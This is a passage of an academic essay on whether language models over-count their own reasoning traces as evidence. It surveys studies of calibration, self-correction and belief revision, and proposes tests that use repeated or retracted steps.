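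Running the model again from scratch does not guarantee independent errors. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) treats separate samples on a fixed prompt as independent, and samples that branch from a shared beginning as dependent. This is correct about the sampling, but separate samples can still be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model misremembers a rule and therefore concludes $A$ in 90% of its runs on a question where $A$ is false. A hundred separate runs will show only that this model tends to conclude $A$. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that separate generations often repeat the same error. Asking a different model is only a limited remedy, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors with each other, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

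Ignoring every repetition would also be a mistake. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates what dependent reports are worth in a simple setting where two sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

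Shao and colleagues then told four models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers got worse, with the average squared distance from the correct probability rising by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised this error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when they were copies. The reports were all in the prompt, so the experiment tests how models weigh other people's repetitions, not their own.

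A reasoner can also count its starting credence twice. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give that credence a weight $w$:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = w \log(\text{old odds}) + \log(\text{strength of the evidence})$$

Bayes' rule requires a weight of $w = 1$ on the old odds, because they already include all the earlier support for the claim. In the example, $w = 2$ would give 0.82 after one trace instead of 0.75. When Kawada and Kellis showed nine models an answer from an outside source on arithmetic problems, the weights on the models' own prior opinions were too low, between 0.20 and 0.65. A general habit of counting prior opinions twice therefore does not explain overconfidence after reasoning.

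### Why an output is not an observation

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a system should not treat its own outputs as observations. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. In these records, "the expert opened box 1" is conclusive evidence that the prize is in box 1. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that box.

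Their remedy comes from the theory of causation, which distinguishes seeing that something happened from making it happen. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the box opened, and write $do(a)$ when the model itself brings $a$ about. Then

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ describes how someone who knows $\theta$ chooses a box, so it does not apply to a guess. A system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having taken them, so the model should drop the factor and keep its probability at 0.5 until the box is open.

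A second example shows how the delusion can survive contrary evidence. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitates the expert and treats its own choices as the expert's. Each time it plays machine 3, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one other machine, by 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, so they double each time the model plays machine 3 and loses. In one simulated run, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. It also settled on a wrong machine in one of the two other runs. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it came to favour machine 1 in all three runs.

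Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models, which learn from text by people who often knew things they did not write down. Someone who writes "therefore 7,391 is prime" in a textbook has usually checked. If a model samples that sentence without having checked, it may continue as though someone had. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the user's tokens are observations and the model's tokens are actions. A follow-up listed by MATS, a research training programme, describes a related problem, in which a model's implicit prediction of who wrote the text so far distorts what it writes next.

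Taken literally, the argument would forbid a model to learn anything from having reached a conclusion. That is too strict for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient. The choice of box 1 had no connection with the prize, whereas a conclusion reached by dividing does have a connection with the truth, because the divisions came out one way and not another. The model goes wrong only if it credits itself with the expert's reliability. Suppose that expert writers conclude $A$ 99% of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Starting from 0.6, there are three ways to treat the words "therefore $A$":

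| How the model treats its own conclusion | New credence in $A$ |
|---|---|
| As an arbitrary choice | 0.60 |
| As the result of reasoning with the model's own success rates | 0.75 |
| As the conclusion of an expert | 0.99 |

The delusion requires a hidden fact that the experts knew and the model does not. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible when the observations reveal enough about that fact. An arithmetic question strictly reveals everything needed to answer it, but for a model that cannot factor 7,391 immediately, the factors might almost as well be hidden, whereas the textbook's author had worked them out. The risk should therefore be greatest where the model writes a conclusion that it cannot check.

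### Confidence that rises without accuracy

*The Cost of Reasoning* reports an extreme case of a model conditioning on its own answers. Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about each of 200 visual mathematics problems and answered it, then did so again over several rounds, with everything it had written still in the conversation. After one round, the probability it gave to its answer rose to nearly 1. Its accuracy did not improve, so the paper attributes the rise to the model's growing tendency to repeat itself.

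This may be double counting or copying. Once the conversation gives "3 inches" as the answer, the model is most likely to repeat it, however confident it is that the answer is correct. The same doubt applies when a model is forced to answer at the end of a trace whose last line already gives the answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers blanked out every mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's trace on 3,900 questions about everyday images, then measured the probability of that answer again. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer brought it back up to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random words brought it only to 0.210. On these questions, then, the presence of the answer in the trace caused most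 of the drop in the score. On the mathematics problems, hiding the answer raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning, because the rest of the working still leads to the answer.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found a similar rise in confidence on text questions. They gave seven models, none trained for reasoning, more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. They then compared the probability each model assigned to its chosen option when it answered directly and when it first reasoned step by step. Every model was more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

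The difference between right and wrong answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because right answers tended to start with higher probabilities and so had less room to rise. The calibration results are stronger evidence. Fu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o, whose accuracy had improved. They then looked only at questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Some increase in confidence is reasonable here, since the reasoning could have led to a different answer but did not. But the calibration error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The models' confidence evidently rose more than the agreement justified, though only slightly more for GPT-4o.

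*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* reports that giving small models a larger reasoning budget can raise their confidence more than their accuracy on problems designed to trap a careless reasoner.

### Phrases that move a model

If a model takes its own words as evidence, phrases irrelevant to the question might change its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for such phrases in the traces of seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. Contrary to what a reader would expect, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, as were runs of words such as "options hmm let". "Let check" and "make mistake" were associated with lower confidence. So were "subtract" and "denote", probably because those words appear in harder questions.

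To test whether the phrases cause the confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. The calibration error fell in six of the seven models, for example from 0.285 to 0.128 in Phi-4 mini. They regard this as a causal effect of the phrases. But when they told the models to use the same phrases, the error also fell in five of the seven, and in Phi-4 mini it fell almost as far, to 0.132. Opposite instructions had similar effects, so the cause may be the added instruction rather than the phrases. Some of the instructions also changed accuracy greatly, so the traces were no longer comparable.

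Inserting a sentence into an otherwise identical trace is a cleaner test. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let nine open reasoning models work on a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of the trace. The model could continue reasoning, and then had to answer or call a tool for help. The models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

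A reasoner that remembers being unsure has some reason to seek help, so responding to the sentence about its competence is not a fault in itself. But the model also has access to the whole trace, and should resist the sentence when the trace contradicts it. Saxena and Upadhyay therefore checked whether the changed decisions suited the model's abilities, meaning that it called the tool on questions it got wrong unaided and answered directly those it got right. A median of 42% of the changed decisions did, only two points more than if the changes had fallen on questions at random. The models followed the sentence without checking it against their actual abilities.

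A model's later reasoning can also depend on the confidence figures it states. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, none of them trained for reasoning, attach a confidence to every step of their solutions to mathematics problems. At their first mistake, the average confidence they stated was between 95% and 99.9%, nearly the same as on sound steps, so the figure carried almost no information about whether a step was right. Yet when Theron changed the figure at the mistake to 10%, the models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 points more often than when it was 95%. The same change on a sound step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

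A model's stated confidence can also barely change when its answer does. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), three identical assertions could make a vision-language model abandon a correct answer, but no model's average stated confidence changed by more than 0.079. An evaluator who checked only stated confidence would have missed the effect of the repeated text.

### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

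*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive contrary evidence. It compared six reasoning models, mostly of 32 billion parameters, with counterparts that do not write long traces, and asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. The two models' accuracy was almost the same, at 73% and 72%, so the improvement did not come from knowing more answers.

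Yoon and colleagues also cut the traces at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace. This is hard to reconcile with simple double counting, because a model that kept counting the same consideration would become more overconfident the longer it wrote. The ordinary models' calibration did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

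To find out which part of the trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of the R1-trained model. Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised the calibration error on the trivia questions from 0.042 to 0.161, about as high as with no trace (0.150), but hardly changed accuracy. This agrees with the arithmetic of the second trace. When the model seriously considers a rival answer and does not end up favouring it, that is new support for the leading answer, because the passage could have ended differently. Restating the case for the leading answer adds no support because it could only have ended in that answer's favour.

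The editing does not quite prove this explanation. A trace with its alternatives removed is a biased selection from what the model wrote, and a reader who took it for the whole trace would become overconfident even if they weighed the evidence correctly. But two further results support the explanation. Ordinary models became better calibrated after Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of traces with this kind of exploration, and GLM-4's calibration error on the trivia questions fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing reasoning models to write more by appending "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration. More text seems to improve calibration only if it contains something that could have changed the answer.

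*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen et al., 2025) found a similar pattern on problems with many solutions, such as listing every timetable that satisfies a set of constraints. The three models that reasoned briefly found a few solutions and were highly confident that they had found them all, with calibration errors above 78%. Models that wrote long traces found more solutions and were less confident. Among these, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error below 10%, but the two open models still had errors above 56%. Here the models were overconfident because they stopped searching too early, and reasoning for longer reduced their overconfidence because they searched further.

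### What separates the cases

The measure of confidence explains much of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues used the probability of the answer token, while Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* used both on the same model and problems, along with a third measure, the share of ten separate runs that agree on an answer. The figures below use the ranking score described above, for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics and for a version of it trained for reasoning:

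| Measure of confidence | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made token probabilities a much worse guide to correctness, while agreement between separate runs became a much better one. A researcher who used only one of these measures could have concluded that reasoning hurt or helped, depending on the measure. Agreement does well because each run starts without the words of the others, so a model cannot increase it by repeating itself within one trace. Agreement can still mislead when every run makes the same error.

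There is also a reason to expect training to spoil token probabilities. Suppose a model's reasoning gives $A$ a 0.75 chance of being correct, and training rewards it only for a correct final answer. If it answers $A$ with probability $q$ and "not $A$" otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Training of this kind therefore pushes the probability of the leading answer towards 1, however uncertain the reasoning leaves the matter. The 0.01 in the table fits this, although it comes from a single pair of models. A probability near 1 at the end of a trace may then reflect a policy of giving the best available answer, and an evaluator would be wrong to read it as certainty.

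*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning that it can solve the question from its confidence afterwards that a particular answer is right. A rise from the first to the second may not be a change of belief, because the two concern different claims. As in the martingale test, the evaluator needs to measure confidence in the same claim before and after reasoning.

Training for reasoning seems to matter mainly because of what it leads a model to write. The ordinary models Yoon tested improved when they imitated exploratory traces, with no change to their weights. But this training does not stop a model from being swayed by its own words, since all the models that followed the inserted sentences in Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment were reasoning models.

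The effect of reasoning depends partly on how much writing can add to the task. When Qwen3-VL-8B named pet breeds from photographs, prompting it to reason lowered the ranking score on all three measures, and even agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26. A trace about a photograph mostly redescribes what the model has already seen, whereas a trace about a number can produce a factor the model did not have before. But this distinction does not hold for every task, because Yoon's trivia questions also require little deduction, and stated confidence improved on them.

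### A test with repeated text

Most of these studies measure calibration over many questions, which shows that confidence is too high but not why. To test for double counting, an evaluator can hold the evidence fixed and vary only the repetition. She takes the trace for 7,391 after the failed division by 17, when a credence of 0.62 in "prime" is warranted, and makes three copies. She leaves the first unchanged, adds "no divisor so far, so it is probably prime" three times to the second, and adds an irrelevant passage of the same length to the third. She then asks the model for its credence in "prime" given each copy.

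The repeated sentence adds no evidence beyond the seven failed divisions, so the model's credence should be the same in all the copies. If the repetition raises it from 0.62 to 0.70, that is more than twice the increase warranted by a failed division by 19, which should raise it only to 0.656. The evaluator should measure credence through stated confidence or a choice between bets as well as token probabilities, which may rise only because the model is copying the last thing it wrote.

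She can also put the sentence in a message from the user. A user who writes that the number is probably prime may have looked it up, so a moderate rise is reasonable. Ortega's argument implies that the same sentence should count for less in the model's own trace, because the model has no hidden source. A model that responds equally to both does not distinguish the user's statements from its own.

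## Testing whether faulty steps are noticed and withdrawn

A model can give its own words exactly the weight its reasoning deserves and still go wrong, because the reasoning may contain mistakes. Suppose a trace has twenty steps, each with a 98% chance of being sound, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that all twenty steps are sound is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

A conclusion can be true even if a step leading to it is faulty. If half of all faulty arguments reach a true conclusion, the conclusion here deserves a credence of only about 0.83. If mistakes are not independent, the chance that every step is sound could range from 0.60, when no trace contains more than one mistake, to 0.98, when the steps in a trace are either all sound or all faulty.

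Skipper and Bjerring prove that a reasoner can be as confident in a conclusion within reach as she is in its premise, but their theorem assumes that she applies every rule correctly. A reasoner who sometimes misapplies a rule should lose a little confidence at each step. A model that starts out certain of its premises and is certain of its conclusion after twenty error-prone steps is therefore overconfident, unless it has checked its work.

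Hume made an early version of this argument in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of mathematics are certain, he wrote, but the people who apply them make mistakes, so everyone should consider how often their reasoning has been right. He added that merchants structure their accounts so that the total is more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would make it. Checking a trace adds reliability in a similar way. If the check catches 80% of faulty traces and never rejects a sound one, passing it raises the chance that all twenty steps are sound from 0.67 to 0.91.

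Hume then argued that a person's estimate of her own reliability may also be wrong, as may her estimate of how good that estimate is, and so on forever. He thought each new doubt must weaken her belief until none is left. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, traces the best-known reply to Thomas Reid and D. G. C. MacNabb, who pointed out that further reflection need not lower the probability. Reflection can even raise it. Suppose the reasoner is unsure of the 98% and thinks her steps are equally likely to be 96% or 100% reliable. The chance that all twenty are sound is then the average of 0.44 and 1, or 0.72, which is higher than before.

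Millican's own objection is that reason does not require anyone to keep questioning the accuracy of their estimates. Someone who has solved 95% of past quadratic equations correctly should pay up to $50 to insure against losing $1,000 if she gets the next one wrong. Asking how accurate that 95% is makes sense only if she has new information about it, such as a record of her past estimates. This seems right, and it is convenient for evaluators, who can measure a model's success rate on similar problems without then estimating the accuracy of that rate.

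### Two ways to take back a step

A check is useful only if the reasoner can give up a step that fails it, and conditionalization does not allow that. Learning $E$ sets the credence in $E$ to 1. If she later learns $F$, her credence in $E$ becomes

$$Cr(E \mid F) = \frac{Cr(E \cap F)}{Cr(F)} = 1$$

because she no longer gives any credence to possibilities in which $E$ is false. Suppose a model conditionalizes on "3 × 3,577 = 10,733" and then notices that the product must end in 1. This contradicts something it is certain of, so its credence in the new fact is 0, and the formula tells it to divide by zero.

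The model can avoid the problem by learning something weaker, such as that it found a factorization that passed a check. This remains true after the mistake comes to light, and further checks can bring the credence in "composite" back down. Jeffrey's rule is a more direct remedy. It allows a step to make $E$ more credible without making it certain:

$$Cr_{\text{new}}(H) = Cr(H \mid E)\,Cr_{\text{new}}(E) + Cr(H \mid \neg E)\,Cr_{\text{new}}(\neg E)$$

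Let $H$ be "10,733 is prime" and $E$ be "3 divides 10,733". A reasoner who knows only the number's size and that it is odd should have a credence in $H$ of 0 if $E$ is true and 0.32 if $E$ is false. If she trusts her multiplication 95% of the time, her credences might develop like this:

| Stage | 3 divides 10,733 | 10,733 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Before dividing by 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| After writing 3 × 3,577 = 10,733 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
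| After noticing that the product must end in 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| After dividing again and getting a remainder of 2 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

In the third row she has only withdrawn a claim. A wrong last digit shows that 3,577 is not the quotient, but 3 might still divide the number, so she should go back to where she started. Only the second division gives her a reason to think that 3 does not divide it.

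Jeffrey's rule does not specify where the new credence in $E$ should come from or how to return to an old one. The second row's credences, 0.95 and 0.02, do not record that the first was once 0.33, so the reasoner has to remember that value or work it out again. A model has an advantage because its earlier text is still in its context.

The other remedy is the logic of belief revision, which deals with claims that a person either believes or does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, its dominant theory is the AGM model, which takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In this theory, contraction removes a belief, and revision adds a new one while removing whatever conflicts with it. The main postulates for revision are:

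- Success: the person believes the new claim.
- Consistency: her beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new claim contradicts itself.
- Inclusion: she believes nothing beyond what follows from her old beliefs together with the new claim.
- Vacuity: if the new claim does not conflict with her old beliefs, she gives none of them up.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent claims lead to the same revision.

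In a contraction, the removed claim must no longer follow from what remains, and the person should give up no more than she has to. These rules leave open which belief should go. A model may believe that 10,733 is composite because it believes that 3 divides 10,733 and that 3 divides no prime except itself. To stop believing the conclusion, it has to give up one of the two premises. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their value for inquiry and giving up the lowest first, so a single calculation would go before a general law. (He called this ranking "epistemic entrenchment", which is unrelated to the belief entrenchment that the Martingale Score measures.)

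Under Recovery, the most disputed postulate, a person who removes a belief and then adds it back should regain every belief she lost. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. If a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, she should not resume believing that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. Similarly, a model that adds the digits of 7,391 wrongly may conclude that the number is divisible by 3 and so has a small divisor. It may then notice the error and withdraw both conclusions. If it later finds that 19 is a divisor, it should restore the conclusion that the number has a small divisor, but not that it is divisible by 3.

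AGM also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a person believes everything that follows from her beliefs. If arithmetic counts as logic, "3 × 3,577 = 10,733" is a contradiction, and a model that believed it would have to believe every sentence. An evaluator can avoid this by treating such equations as single units, as Garber did with entailments. She can also use a related theory that does not require Recovery and starts from a belief base, a set of sentences that need not include their consequences. A trace resembles a belief base because the model writes down some steps and leaves most of their consequences unwritten.

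### Steps a model rejects when asked

A model has to notice a faulty step before it can withdraw it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic. Each basic step states that one formula follows from a few others, so a program can check it. For nine of the strongest models, they took one invalid step from each proof with a logical error (928 steps in all) and asked the model that had written the step whether its conclusion followed.

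The models rejected all 928 steps and gave counterexamples. They rated the question as easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5. In one proof, GPT-5.2 had concluded "A15" from "A16 or A15". Gemini 3.1 had concluded "A4" from "A10" and "if A4 then A10", perhaps because it confused the conditional with the premise before it, which would have made the step valid. A model that rejected every step, valid or not, would also score 100%, but it could not produce correct counterexamples.

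Arkoudas and Batzoglou overstate how often a model's proofs conflict with its own judgments. They put the chance at nearly 40% for GPT-5.2, but they read this figure off an index whose logarithmic scale magnifies small shares. The actual share is 58 of 300 proofs, or 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most such proofs, at 54%.

Their data also show that mistakes are not independent. They estimate that logical errors affect from 0.9% of proof lines for GPT-5.2 to 4% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 made at least 1,659 logical errors in its 300 proofs, more than five per proof on average, yet 44% of its proofs were correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in the incorrect ones. Multiplying an average reliability twenty times, as at the start of this section, would therefore underestimate the chance of a correct proof on easy problems and overestimate it on hard ones.

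An evaluator should not count a step as something the model learned just because the model wrote it. If the model rejects the step when asked about it separately, any confidence it drew from that step was unsupported by its own standards. The 928 steps also violate the requirement that a trace contain no fault an easy check would reveal, since the models caught the faults every time they were asked separately. A model's acceptance of a step is weaker evidence than its rejection, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

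The result is encouraging in one way because, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out, a model that can recognize its own errors can repair them on a second look. Checking would not help if the model consistently believed its invalid steps.

Finding an error is harder when the model has to read a whole proof. In another task, the models checked 300 proofs, 53 of which the researchers had corrupted. GPT-5.2 recognized 91% of the corrupted proofs as wrong but identified the faulty line in only 64%, and it rejected 12% of the sound proofs. Gemini 3.0 Pro recognized 98% of the corrupted proofs and found the faulty line in 91%. A model that detects an error in its trace but can't locate it may withdraw a correct claim instead.

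### When someone else points out the error

Several benchmarks don't test noticing, because they tell the model what has changed. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one, Belief-R, based on a psychological experiment from 1989. A model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It concludes that she will study late. It then reads that she will study late if the library stays open, and should now conclude that she may or may not. When the extra sentence instead says that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, the model should keep its first conclusion.

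Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, and found that those that were good at updating tended to be worse at keeping a conclusion that didn't need to change. However, the benchmark's correct answers are based on what most people say. In strict logic, the first two premises still imply that the woman will study late, even after the sentence about the library being open is added. Some of the models that "failed" to update may have been applying the rules of logic.

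*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models against the AGM postulates in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually accepted the new claim and avoided contradictions, as Success and Consistency require, but they often violated Inclusion and changed beliefs unrelated to the new claim. After several revisions in a row, they kept retracted information and dropped unaffected beliefs. The two models trained for reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than the ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over repeated ones. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may well do better. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona also found that models often lost logical consistency when facts and rules were added and removed over a conversation.

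In *AGM-Bench*, models break the rules in both directions, so a general reluctance to change cannot be the whole explanation. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of failure. In one of its tasks, a model sees number triples such as 3, 8, 1, each labelled as obeying or breaking a hidden rule. After each triple, the model lists every candidate rule that still fits. A later message corrects an earlier label, and rules that the wrong label had excluded may become possible again. A second task has the same structure but asks about faults in an electrical circuit.

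Qwen3.5-9B failed to update correctly after a correction in 60% of the rule problems and 63% of the circuit problems. It also changed its list when it should have kept it in 47% and 43% of cases, respectively. These rates overstate how often individual runs fail, because a problem counts as a failure if any of its repeated runs goes wrong. With five independent runs per problem, a model that fails 17% of runs would fail about 60% of problems.

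The model failed more often as the gap between the wrong label and its correction grew. When Xu and colleagues had the model rank all the candidate rules, those that a correction had made possible again often stayed near the bottom, apparently because the withdrawn label still counted against them.

Telling Qwen3.5-9B to re-evaluate every candidate after a correction raised its failure rate on the rule problems from 60% to 69%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the right list reduced the rate to 8%. Although this training used only rule problems, it also reduced update failures on circuit problems from 63% to 21%. The ability to take back a belief therefore seems to depend more on training than on knowing the procedure.

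### When the model has to find the error itself

Nobody points out a model's errors while it is writing a trace, so it has to find them itself. Researchers in 2023 found that language models generally could not correct their own reasoning without outside help. Reasoning models do somewhat better. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of them, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find every point in a trace where the reasoning reached an answer, and compared each answer with the next.

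More than 90% of the passages between two answers confirmed the first, whether it was right or wrong. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. These are net gains, so if 5 traces in 100 go from wrong to right and 2 go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points. Since accuracy rose for every model, more answers were corrected than spoiled.

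The 2% figure makes the models seem worse at correcting themselves than they are, because most first answers were already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it got 80.9% of the problems right, compared with 84.7% when it could continue. Continuing therefore reduced the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth, which shows a real but limited ability to self-correct. The study also counts only changes made after a complete answer, so it excludes cases where a model writes a wrong product and corrects it on the next line before reaching its first answer.

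The models reviewed their work more often on easy problems than on hard ones, although Good's theorem implies that a check is worth more where a mistake is more likely. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on sets of traces, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all, but the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed at about 4 to 6% in every version.

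The wording of a trace is a poor measure of correction. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a model trained to recover from mistakes that wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on a set of competition problems, compared with 60 times for a more conventionally trained model. The higher count does not show that the mistakes stopped affecting its answers. Internal measurements also show that "wait" often appears without a change of belief. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they checked an answer. Many traces started again without identifying why the previous attempt had failed. In AGM terms, such a restart is not a contraction, because the model has not identified a belief to give up.

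### Whether a withdrawn claim still has influence

A model cannot delete what it has written, so a false line loses its influence only if the model has learned to discount it.

Models seem to backtrack well when they can redo the work, as in the experiment where Zhou and colleagues planted a false remark in the trace. A fresh calculation gives the model a replacement for the old claim. Backtracking is probably less effective when the false claim had ruled something out. If a model rejects option C because of a bad argument and later withdraws the argument, it should consider C again, but the low-ranked rules in Xu's experiment suggest it may not. That evidence is indirect because those corrections came from a user, and a model might treat its own corrections differently.

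An evaluator can measure the remaining influence with three versions of a trace about 10,733. In the first, the model divides by 3 and gets a remainder of 2. The second contains the false product 3 × 3,577 = 10,733, then a sentence that withdraws it, then the same correct division. The third contains only the false product. She forces an answer at the end of each and records the credence in "prime". The share of the false claim's influence that survives its withdrawal is

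$$\frac{Cr_{\text{never written}} - Cr_{\text{withdrawn}}}{Cr_{\text{never written}} - Cr_{\text{not withdrawn}}}$$

By the earlier figures, the credence should be 0.32 after the first trace and 0.02 after the third. If it is also 0.32 after the second, the retraction was complete. If it is 0.26, a fifth of the faulty step's influence remained. The evaluator should also repeat the test without the correct division, to find out whether the retraction works on its own. The comparison is then with a trace that stops before dividing by 3, where the credence should be 0.22.

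The test also needs a correct step that the model should not withdraw. If the evaluator inserts "wait, that's wrong" after "19 × 389 = 7,391", a good reasoner will multiply again, get the same product and keep its answer. A model that withdraws the step without checking it is only responding to the phrase, so its retractions of false claims deserve less credit too.

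## Whether the lesson outlasts the trace

A person who finds that 7,391 = 19 × 389 will usually remember for a while that the number is not prime. A language model keeps the factorization only as text in its context, so if a user opens a new conversation and makes the model answer immediately, it starts from its old credence and may again say that 7,391 is prime.

Whether the model has learned anything depends on what counts as the learner. The weights have not changed, but combined with the text so far, they now produce a better answer. Smolin and Wilder call this combination an instance of the model. They stopped models after an initial stretch of reasoning, continued from that point in separate copies, and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to an instance rather than to the model as a whole.

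### Information held for some purposes only

Philosophers call their theory of minds that know something in one situation and not in another "fragmentation". David Lewis, who helped to start it, once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that he never noticed the conflict because different beliefs guided him on different occasions.

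Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask for an English word that ends in "mt". Many people can't think of one, although they can spell "dreamt" and would agree at once that it ends in "mt" if someone mentioned the word. Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an access table, which lists situations and the information available to her in each.

Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, uses the idea to solve the problem of old evidence. When a physicist evaluates relativity, she opens a fragment for that task, with its own probability function $P_t$ and background knowledge $K$. She leaves the excess in Mercury's motion, $E$, out of $K$, so $E$ can support the theory $H$ in the usual way:

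$$P_t(H \mid E \wedge K) > P_t(H \mid K)$$

Suppose that in this fragment she gives relativity a credence of 0.1, and thinks $E$ is certain if relativity is true and 5% likely if it is false. Taking $E$ into account raises her credence in relativity to 0.1/0.145, or about 0.69. In the fragment she uses for teaching astronomy, her credence in $E$ remains 1. To stop people from inventing a fragment for any conclusion they like, Fleisher requires all of a person's fragments to weigh evidence by similar standards. He also limits what else she may drop along with $E$, for example by AGM theory's rules of contraction.

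Fleisher argues that Garber-style solutions already depend on fragmentation, because they apply probability to a few sentences at a time. He adds that they fail for physics students, who usually hear that relativity explains Mercury's orbit before they learn the theory, so the entailment is old evidence for them too. This gives his account an advantage on the ahistorical problem. But the credences within each of his fragments obey the ordinary axioms, so his account treats the physicist as seeing immediately what relativity entails. It explains why the orbit supports the theory but not what Einstein gained by calculating. That omission matters for reasoning traces, which consist mostly of calculation.

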